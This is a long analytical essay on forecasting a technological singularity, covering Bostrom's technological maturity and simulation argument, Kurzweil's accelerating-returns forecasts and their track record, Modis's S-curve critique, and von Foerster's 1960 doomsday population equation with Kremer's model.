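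But a butterfly can't foresee pesticides, which matter more to butterflies than nets do. The best reply to all these critics is similar, that the constraints are real but leave open most of what people would want to know. For example, the speed of light has no bearing on whether a superhuman mind would let humans live. Nielsen himself called the limits he had listed arguably not so interesting, and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve.

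Strong superhumanity also makes economics harder to apply. Economists usually assume separate agents who own things and trade them, and Vinge wrote that arguments about economic return would have to consider "just who (or what) is getting the economic return". If minds merge and split, it isn't obvious what counts as a competitor. However, Vinge also modeled such minds on the business corporation, which can change size and pass on its knowledge when it fails, and economists can say a fair amount about corporations.

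Vinge eventually admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and he settled for the weaker claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person but would have extraordinarily good intuition.

Hanson had little objection to the milder wording but disputed the timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that the world might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technology, but Vinge thought this likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

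The milder claim is much easier to defend, but it implies only that forecasts become vaguer and less reliable, not that prediction ends. How much vaguer depends on what someone is trying to forecast, not simply on how far ahead they look. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position an hour into her journey may be very hard to predict, although she will predictably be at her destination after five. He adds that ruling out even one scenario, or having grounds to think one likelier than another, is already a degree of prediction. The chess argument behind the event horizon also fails to rule out prediction, because a weak player who can't foresee Deep Blue's next move can still safely bet on who will win.

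The outcome is predictable in both examples because something fixes the end point. The traveller has chosen a destination, and Deep Blue's programmers designed it to win. A forecaster of the far future would need something similar, such as a ceiling on technology that a civilisation approaches whichever route it takes. The civilisation would also have to last long enough to reach that ceiling, and Bostrom counts extinction and repeated collapse among the possible futures.

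## Bostrom's idea of technological maturity

A civilisation close to such a ceiling has reached technological maturity. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013), Bostrom defined this as having capabilities that give "a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" that anyone could feasibly achieve.

A technologically mature civilisation could presumably send self-replicating probes to other stars, where they would build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies further. It could redesign human biology. Its computers could run whole-brain emulations, which are working software copies of human brains, and entirely artificial minds that are sentient and superintelligent. Bostrom also expected capabilities that nobody can yet imagine.

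In a note, Bostrom requires only that a mature civilisation could develop and deploy these technologies easily and quickly if it decided to, not that it has built any of them. A society of superintelligent machines able to invent them rapidly would therefore already qualify. Because he doesn't specify how quickly, two people could agree about every event in the future and still date maturity centuries apart.

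Maturity is about how well a civilisation can use what it has, so a mature civilisation might also be small. Bostrom expects one to start with a single planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources within its reach.

### The completion conjecture

Bostrom expects a civilisation to reach technological maturity because of his technological completion conjecture, which he set out in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is that a civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How the sand is poured determines where the piles rise first, but the box fills up if the pouring goes on for long enough. He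 argues that a civilisation will eventually obtain even a capability that everyone neglects, either indirectly or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, extends the conjecture to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow, although an earlier revision kept Bostrom's restriction to "important basic" capabilities. A civilisation may have no use for most of what physics allows, and a single physically possible device that nobody ever invented because it was useless would refute this stronger version.

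Bostrom names two ways his own version could be false. Some important technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued.

To be unreachable, a technology would have to be something like an enormously complex system that fails if any part is wrong, and that engineers can't build by trial and error or from parts they test separately. Ordinary difficulty wouldn't be enough, because a long series of hard but feasible steps only takes a long time. Bostrom mentions the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that safety mechanisms often backfire by making a system more complicated, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued that software had run into a complexity barrier. He replies that to keep humanity from a posthuman condition,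 such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all at once, which seems unlikely. That is a good defence of the posthuman condition, which people could reach by several routes, but a weaker defence of the conjecture, because a single important capability that stays out of reach would refute it.

People might also refuse to develop a technology. In the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*, two researchers argue that power over social choices about technology, rather than technology itself, determines the future, and that the people who hold this power find it convenient if technology looks inevitable. Bostrom could accept much of this, since his conjecture leaves open the order in which technologies arrive and whether anyone uses them. But he doubts that a refusal could last, because it would have to bind every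 country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years. The means of enforcing it, such as mind control or intensive worldwide surveillance, might change human life so much that the result would itself count as posthuman.

This reply works best against a halt to all research. A civilisation that banned only one easily made weapon would have a much simpler task, and its success would be a counterexample to the conjecture. The civilisation could still be technologically mature, though, if it could build the weapon quickly after lifting the ban.

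Bostrom relies on what Drexler calls theoretical applied science to find out which capabilities lie ahead. A researcher takes a machine that nobody can build yet and uses established physical laws or computer simulation to work out whether it would function and what it could do. For example, Drexler designed a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would carry out 10²¹ instructions a second. Such an analysis doesn't show when the machine will be built, and it doesn't always settle whether the machine is feasible. Bostrom concedes that a considerable amount of this work on molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, has not produced a consensus.

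### The simulation argument

The best-known use of the idea predates the 2012 definition. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom described a "posthuman" stage, at which humankind has most of the capabilities that can currently be shown to be consistent with physical laws and limits on material and energy. Unlike maturity, this stage is defined by what present science can establish, so the definition doesn't require knowing the maximum possible capabilities. Bostrom restated the paper's argument in terms of technological maturity in *Are you in a computer simulation?* (2016).

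A posthuman civilisation could use its computers to run ancestor-simulations that each reproduce the entire mental history of humankind in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take from the computing power of the brain. Scaling up from software that replicates how the retina enhances contrast gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second for a whole brain, while counting the brain's synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. He then multiplied the lowest and highest figures by 100 billion people, 50 years per person and 30 million seconds per year. For the computer, he used the futurist Robert Bradbury's rough estimate that a machine with about the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second.

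| | Lowest brain estimate | Highest brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for one brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |
| Operations for all human history | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | 1.5 × 10³⁷ |
| Time on the planet-sized computer | 15 billionths of a second | 15 millionths of a second |
| Human histories per second | 67 million | 67,000 |

Bostrom's published total for human history is 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, roughly fifteen times less than the product of his own factors. With his total, the computer needs at most a millionth of a second. The mistake does not change the conclusion, and he had allowed for errors of several orders of magnitude.

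The power supply is a bigger problem. In 2012, Bostrom described Bradbury's 10⁴² operations a second as the amount that a star could power. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. If a planet-sized computer were limited to that much power and slowed down in proportion, simulating one human history could take about nine hours, so it could still run nearly a thousand a year.

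These figures leave out the simulated people's surroundings, which Bostrom thinks would take little computing power to add. The simulators would have to fill in only what somebody is observing. They could simulate distant stars crudely and leave out microscopic detail until someone looked through a microscope. If a simulated physicist noticed something odd, the simulators could edit the physicist's brain or go back a few seconds and try again. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that astrophysics makes it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom replied that such critiques assume a fully comprehensive simulation, which his argument never required.

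The rest of the argument is a fraction. Let P be the share of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, I the share of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If simulated and original histories contain the same number of people on average, the share of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is:

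F = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

The 1 stands for the original history. Suppose N is a million, which the planet-sized computer could complete in less than a day at full power. If one civilisation in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, and one in a hundred of those is interested, then P × I × N is 100 and F is 100/101, or about 99%. For F to be a half, P × I would have to be one in a million.

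Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions is true: almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage, almost none that reach it are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. The second could be true, for instance, if nearly all advanced civilisations came to regard such simulations as cruel and enforced a ban, or if nearly all their members lost the desire to run them.

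Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from the share of people who are simulated to how confident someone should be of being simulated. If 30% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, someone who hasn't taken a test should be 30% confident of carrying it. Likewise, people who learned that 99% of those with experiences like theirs were simulated, and who had no evidence about which group they were in, should be 99% confident of being simulated. In a 2019 conversation with Bostrom, the podcaster Joe Rogan focused on the possibility that we are early and nobody has made the simulations yet. Bostrom answers that if everyone, simulated or not, guessed that they were early, almost everyone would be wrong.

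None of this shows that we live in a simulation. In 2003, Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three propositions. In 2025, he gave the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declined to name a number.

The argument contains no date, so it doesn't depend on a singularity. P could be the same whether civilisations take fifty years to reach the posthuman stage or hundreds of thousands, and a person who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible can accept every step. Speed would matter only if it affected how many civilisations were destroyed, and so changed P. Bostrom notes that if humanity came close to maturity with no clear peril in sight, early extinction would be less likely and the other two propositions more likely.

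If we live in a simulation, we may never reach technological maturity. Simulating a posthuman civilisation and all its computers might take too much computing power, so Bostrom suggests that the simulators might shut a simulation down when its inhabitants are about to become posthuman. The simulators' computing resources would then limit our technology, even if our own physics allowed more.

### Maturity and existential risk

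Bostrom also uses maturity to define what it would mean for humanity to fail. An existential risk, in his 2012 paper, threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. There are four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off too early.
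- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them.

A world run by machines without consciousness would be a flawed realisation, since it could be very wealthy with nobody to enjoy the wealth. So would a good start that is bound to decay, for example because humanity has split into factions that can't stop competing. Bostrom thinks the main risk of subsequent ruination may come from hostile outsiders, such as extraterrestrials or the people running our simulation. But he would call it an "existential success" if humanity realised a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out because the universe had run down.

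Bostrom thinks it matters far more that humanity reaches technological maturity in good order than that it does so soon, and he calls even a delay of several million years "brief". But he doesn't recommend standing still. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could have stayed on the launch pad for a long time, and it could travel through space for a long time, but it will crash if it tries to hover until its fuel runs out.

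Bostrom estimates how much human life the outcome could allow. If Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ more people could live. If biological humans settle the reachable universe, one lower bound is 10³⁴ years of human life. If most future minds run on computers, the lower bound is 10⁵⁴ years.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk by the loss of such huge quantities of value. They call this the "Techno-Utopian Approach" and argue that it rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that don't represent what most people value. Their objection probably applies most strongly to the class of permanent stagnation. If people lived happily for a billion years with technology slightly better than today's, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definitions,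 and he considers stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction.

Bostrom's partial answer is that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, and that people should keep their options open because they may be badly confused about what is valuable. A plateau that nobody could escape would close those options. But his definition also covers a society in which each generation is free to continue towards maturity but decides not to. The case for keeping an option open doesn't explain why never using it would be a catastrophe.

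### A solved world

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that humanity reaches technological maturity safely and asks what people would do all day. Human labour would be obsolete, and people would live in "post-instrumentality", in which nobody needs their efforts for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that Bostrom regards losing one's job to a machine as "shallow redundancy". Under "deep redundancy", people would not need to exercise, because nanobots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study, because AI could edit new knowledge into their brains.

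Bostrom adds that human nature becomes "entirely malleable" at maturity. He calls the extreme case a "plastic utopia", which the newspaper The Independent describes as a world where people can configure anything as they like, including their bodies and mental states. This malleability makes the older definition harder to apply, because economists usually judge productivity by how well an economy supplies what people want. If people can edit their wants, they can become fully satisfied by wanting less, and their satisfaction no longer shows how capable their civilisation is.

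The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes that technological maturity would feel like a solved world. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he points out that some goods stay scarce whatever the technology. Only one person can come first in a contest, and only a despot can control everyone else. Bostrom discusses these limits too, but Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom underplays them, because any AI system that can copy itself and pass on a stable design will start an evolutionary lineage. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially. The space they can reach grows only with the cube of time, even if they spread at nearly the speed of light, so they will eventually run short of resources, and many superintelligences will have conflicting plans for the same matter.

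Schwitzgebel expects that evolution might often reward cooperation, so the competition need not be hostile. He guesses that any future without competition would be unstable, since a single fast-growing lineage would be enough to start it. An exception would be a future with a world government that could detect and stop such a lineage. Bostrom had already listed evolutionary competition among machines as one way a mature civilisation could decay. The two therefore agree that a civilisation could have near-total control over nature while its individual members had very little.

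### Is there one ceiling?

Bostrom's definition assumes that there is a maximum to be close to. In 2003, he admitted that it was hard to be confident of any upper limit on posthuman computing power, because physicists still lack a complete theory and new physics might offer ways round the limits they now accept. Even under the accepted limits, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform up to 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, 500 million times as many as Bradbury's planet-sized machine. A civilisation that had built Bradbury's computer might be near the maximum or far below it, depending on how much of that gap engineering could close.

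This uncertainty does not weaken the simulation argument, which needs only a lower bound on computing power. A higher limit would let a civilisation run the same simulations with a smaller share of its computing power. The uncertainty is a greater problem for Bostrom's classes of existential risk, in which stagnation is a catastrophe but maturity may be a success. A civilisation that had discovered nothing important for ten thousand years might not be able to tell which of the two it had reached.

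It is also unclear whether capability can be measured on a single scale, as it is in Bostrom's charts of humanity's possible futures. There is no fact about whether a civilisation with superb medicine and poor spacecraft is more advanced than one with poor medicine and superb spacecraft. This should matter less near the top of the scale, because a civilisation that can do almost everything will outperform a less advanced one on almost every measure. But some capabilities exclude others. If everyone can send messages that only the recipient can read, no government can read everyone's messages. A civilisation has to choose between such capabilities, so there may be several ways of being as advanced as possible.

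### Would simulated people be conscious?

The simulation argument also depends on substrate-independence, the view that a mind needs the right computational structure but not any particular material. Bostrom assumes this without arguing for it, though he needs only a fairly weak version. He assumes that a program would be conscious if it reproduced a human brain's computations in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. This leaves open whether a program that only behaved like a person would be conscious.

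The Weird Things blog post *looking for a ghost in the machine, redux* (2011) disputes even this. It argues that neurons don't behave like logic gates and that much of the brain's activity is background noise, so a complete brain model would produce only "a stream of readouts". That conclusion may be right, but the noise is a poor reason to accept it, because a computer can simulate noise too.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligent AI might not be conscious because it would find everything easy and so would not need effortful conscious thought. Schwitzgebel replies that competition with other superintelligences would keep life difficult. In any case, Schneider's suggestion is less of a threat to the simulation argument, because a faithful simulation of a human brain would need to include the processes behind human effort.

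If substrate-independence is false, the simulation argument fails, because anyone who is conscious could conclude that they are not simulated. The definition of technological maturity would lose one of its listed capabilities, the creation of sentient machines, but would otherwise stay the same. *The Future of Humanity* notes that brain emulations would transform the economy whether or not they had experiences. The value of reaching maturity would change much more, with Bostrom's lower bound falling from 10⁵⁴ years of life to 10³⁴, which is still about 10¹⁶ times what he thinks Earth alone could support.

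## Kurzweil's forecast from accelerating computation

Bostrom's completion conjecture gives no dates, but Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He bases both dates on the falling price of computing, and has held to the first since 1999 and the second since 2005.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes evolution, first biological and then technological, as a process in which each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so better computers help them develop the next ones sooner. As computing gets cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on it, and some of that spending pays for further improvement.

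Kurzweil accepts that progress in any one method of computing follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening as the method nears its limit. But he expects engineers to switch to another method when that happens. He counts five so far: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits replacing flat chips.

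Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. The line curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth, because the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

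Kurzweil also claimed that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at the pace reached by its end, which gives 20,460 years. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000. A bigger difficulty is that progress has no unit of measurement, unlike computing speed, which can be measured in calculations per second.

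### How he gets to 2029 and 2045

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, uses 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. If computing power doubles every year, that thousandfold difference moves the date by ten years.

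Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020, though the appendix says 2023. The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he thought scientists would have effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. He thought engineers could use this hardware and software to build a machine that passed the Turing test by 2029, so that judges chatting with it by text could not tell it from a person. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test.

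The later date rests on a comparison between computers and everyone's brains together. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ calculations a second make 10²⁶. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the calculation from the book:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
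| New computing capacity each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil set the date of the singularity, which he described as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", at 2045. He predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He rejected the early 2030s as the date because he did not expect the changes by then to be profound enough.

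AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil gives no reason in his argument for setting the threshold at a billion times human capacity. The choice affects the date. With spending fixed at a trillion dollars, the formula Kurzweil fitted to his data reaches a million times human capacity in about 2042, a billion times in 2049 and a trillion times in 2055. The date for the billion-fold threshold is therefore about four years later than his forecast of 2045.

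### Why his curve never becomes infinite

In Kurzweil's model, computing power grows with knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows with computing power and exponentially rising spending. Computing power therefore grows doubly exponentially, which means it eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but, as Ord notes, remains finite at every date.

Kurzweil knew that slightly stronger feedback would make the growth hyperbolic, with a true mathematical singularity. He rejected hyperbolic growth because the data fitted a double exponential and because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine "given apparently finite resources of matter and energy".

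In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that the whole universe could perform about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, and guessed that civilisation would be capable of 10⁶⁰ in 2099. The new computers made in 2045 would together perform 10³⁵. By his figures, the singularity is therefore an early stage, and anything like technological maturity lies well beyond the end of the century.

### What he has kept and changed

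In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but changed his description of 2045. He predicted that people would connect their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud" and by 2045 would have extended their minds millions of times over. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he said that human intelligence "will expand a millionfold", according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). If everyone's intelligence grew a millionfold, the total would be a million times today's, a thousandth of what he forecast in 2005. He had always expected people to merge with machines, but he reduced the forecast increase without moving the date, which suggests that the date never depended much on the size of the increase.

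He has also kept to his dates in interviews. In 2024 he told Science Friday that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 and that he was sticking with 2045. In 2026 he was still predicting 2029 for AGI. Musk had predicted 2026, but TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes Kurzweil as replying that "we really won't be convinced in 2026" and that 2027 or 2028 was possible. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (21 November 2026), he gives no dates but says that putting language and purpose into machines is one more way people expand who they are.

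In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The joke suits forecasts whose dates keep moving back, but Kurzweil hasn't changed his date for the singularity, and 20 years from 2026 is within a year of it.

### Computing power per dollar since 2005

Kurzweil reported that, by the time he wrote his 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling every sixteen months. In 2005 he had claimed a doubling every year, which would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 260,000 over the same eighteen years. His law implied that the doublings should have come even faster than that.

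His recent figures for other periods show a similar pace. The longest comparison comes from remarks on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, and the others are from the 2024 book.

| Period | Gain in computing per dollar | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 to about 2025 | 75 quadrillion times | 18 months |
| 1959 to 2023 | 1.6 trillion times | 19 months |
| 1969 to 2016 | 2.8 billion times | 18 months |
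| 2005 to 2023 | 11,200 times | 16 months |

There may be a slight acceleration here, but nothing like a fall in doubling time from three years to one. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the trend is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". He meant that the trend is reliable, and the straight line is evidence of that. But a straight line on a logarithmic graph shows ordinary exponential growth, whereas in 2001 Kurzweil had presented it as a surprising discovery that the line bent upward.

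*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since the book, used Kurzweil's own data to show that $1,000 of computing in 2023 fell short of 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about a factor of 100. If computing per dollar continues to double every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁹ calculations a second in 2045, which the essay treats as the best case. Spending a trillion dollars a year would then add a hundred times the capacity of all human brains, far less than the billion times Kurzweil forecast.

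Kurzweil has two ways to narrow the gap. In the 2024 book he lowered his estimate of the brain's capacity to 10¹⁴, which is roughly what $1,000 bought in 2023. The lower figure may well be right, but it preserves the date by lowering the threshold, and it raises the 2045 multiple only from a hundred to ten thousand. He also says that better software multiplies the gains from hardware, which is true and could matter more, but his 2005 calculation of the singularity's date counted only hardware.

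His other predictions have also tended to be too early. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that volunteers from the online forum LessWrong checked 172 predictions he made in 1999 for the following decade and judged 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. But he was often right about where technology was going, and many of the things he had expected by 2009 had happened by 2020.

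### Who chooses the milestones?

Kurzweil applied his law to the whole history of life as well as to computers. He wrote that the first cells took billions of years to evolve, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, and a major shift in technology now takes only a few years. On a chart, such milestones get closer together toward the present.

Critics object that people choose the milestones in hindsight. People also know the recent past in more detail, so a historian who gives the last century as many entries as the previous ten combined will find acceleration whatever happened. Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists drawn up by other people and institutions. This addresses the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory, but all the lists could still share a bias towards recent events.

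*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of long-term technology forecasts, reports that much of Kurzweil's data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became his most persistent critic. Modis had combined milestones from twelve sources with a list of his own, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he treats 27 milestones as equally important and assumes that each one's complexity is inversely proportional to the wait before the next. Halving the gap between two milestones therefore doubles the complexity of the first, so any clustering of milestones automatically appears as acceleration on the chart. This weakens Kurzweil's and Modis's conclusions equally.

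The LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* makes a similar complaint about the charts of individual technologies, accusing him of cherry-picking because he doesn't mention the many technologies that have broken his law. Passenger aircraft, for instance, have flown at about the same speed for seventy years. Kurzweil defends the law by arguing that it shows up most precisely in information technology, and that everything important will eventually become information technology. The second claim is a forecast, so it can't be evidence for the law.

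### S-curves

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of milestones. Growth on an S-curve depends on how much has already happened and how much room is left, so the early part looks exponential. The S-curve he fitted to the 27 milestones reaches its midpoint in about 1990, which would mean change has been slowing since then.

Modis proposed a test of the exponential trend, which implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he says that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next milestone at about 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But deciding whether the neural networks of the 2010s were a milestone takes the same kind of hindsight as compiling the original lists of milestones.

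In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) estimated how much growth remains once an apparently exponential trend begins to have serious effects on society. From data on US oil production, world population and transistors per chip, he concluded that the final ceiling is at most about fourteen times the level at that point. Computing power per dollar has easily exceeded that limit, since a fourteenfold gain takes only about five years at sixteen months per doubling. Modis had also predicted in 2005 that internet use in the United States would level off at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%.

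Kurzweil answers the general point by arguing that each new method of computing starts a new S-curve. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves fits inside a larger one, which must also flatten. Kurzweil grants this but expects the flattening to come after the singularity, too late to matter.

So they disagree mainly about when growth will level off, as Kurzweil has said himself. Early data can't settle this, because an S-curve with a ceiling a thousand times higher looks almost the same at first as one with a ceiling a million times higher. Physics leaves a great deal of room for growth, since Kurzweil estimates that a one-kilogram computer could perform 10⁴² calculations a second. But engineers may not find the next method in time, and it may not be cheap.

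### Is computing power enough?

Many critics have objected that a fast computer isn't necessarily an intelligent one. Kurzweil agrees, and wrote in 2001 that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to arrive on time because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and working models soon followed the scan data. AI Impacts observes that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with hardware progress.

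The neuroscientist David Linden thought Kurzweil had confused collecting data with understanding it. Genome sequencing, for example, became exponentially cheaper while the understanding of genetics grew slowly. Linden was right about the brain, since neuroscientists did not have effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. The most capable AI systems came from training neural networks on huge amounts of data rather than from modeling the brain.

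That outcome still supports part of Kurzweil's case. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls a 1964 visit to Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network. Rosenblatt thought that stacking many layers of artificial neurons would overcome the network's weaknesses, but he died before he could try it. Such networks did not become practical on a large scale until the mid-2010s, half a century later, when computing was cheap enough. The price of hardware was therefore a major reason for the delay.

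Kurzweil's argument is a good reason to watch the price of computing, but a poor basis for a date as exact as 2029. His figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second was an estimate of the computation needed to run a mind. The main limit on neural networks was the computation needed to train them, which can't be inferred from the brain's speed.

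## Economic history as evidence for a singularity

Kurzweil's data on computing begin with the machines of the 1890 US census, but a broader case for a singularity uses world population and output going back thousands of years. Over most of history, their growth rates seem to have risen as they got larger, like the hyperbolic bank account. The best-known singularity date calculated from such growth passed in November 2026.

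### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They took two dozen estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found a curve that fitted them with a typical error of about 7%:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years, so the bracket is the number of years left before doomsday. Because the exponent is nearly 1, population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

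Models of animal populations often assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster's team assumed the opposite for people, reasoning that creatures that communicate can work together against nature, so a larger group may live better and grow faster. In the team's model, population becomes infinite on a particular date. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

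The .87 in the formula corresponds to 13 November, but the exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that the date was von Foerster's birthday and that the original article gave a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year, in billions of people.

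| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the real population was above the curve. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date. The curve overtook the population at about that time and then rose far above it. By the middle of 2025 the formula implied a population of 131 billion, growing by 72% a year. Moving the singularity to 2032, the far end of the margin of error, still gives about 27 billion.

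The fit failed because families shrank in one country after another as incomes rose. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. But the 1960 article ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to keep the average family at just above two children, which it described as extraordinarily difficult to set up. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and was more interested in how a society might regulate itself. That seems right, but the curve is still unreliable for forecasting, because someone who trusted it in 1990, after three decades of success, would have been badly wrong by 2010.

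### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team were engineers, and they chose their equation without building an economic model. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which describes a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast. If p is the population and g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate g × p.
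2. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the last. If land accounts for a third of output, technology that is 1% better can feed 3% more people at the same income.
3. Population rises until income per person is back where it started, as the economist Thomas Malthus argued. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology, at the rate 3 × g × p.

The growth rate is then proportional to the population itself, which is the hyperbola again.

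Kremer checked this against estimates that go back a million years. A population of about 125,000 grew by roughly 0.0003% a year. The rate was about 0.06% in AD 1, with 170 million people; 0.8% in 1900, with 1.6 billion; and 2% in 1960, with 3 billion. On average, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth, and population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

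Kremer rejected the alternative explanation that technology sped up by itself, with each invention making the next one easier regardless of how many people there were. To match the history of population, a doubling of technology would have to make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything close to that much.

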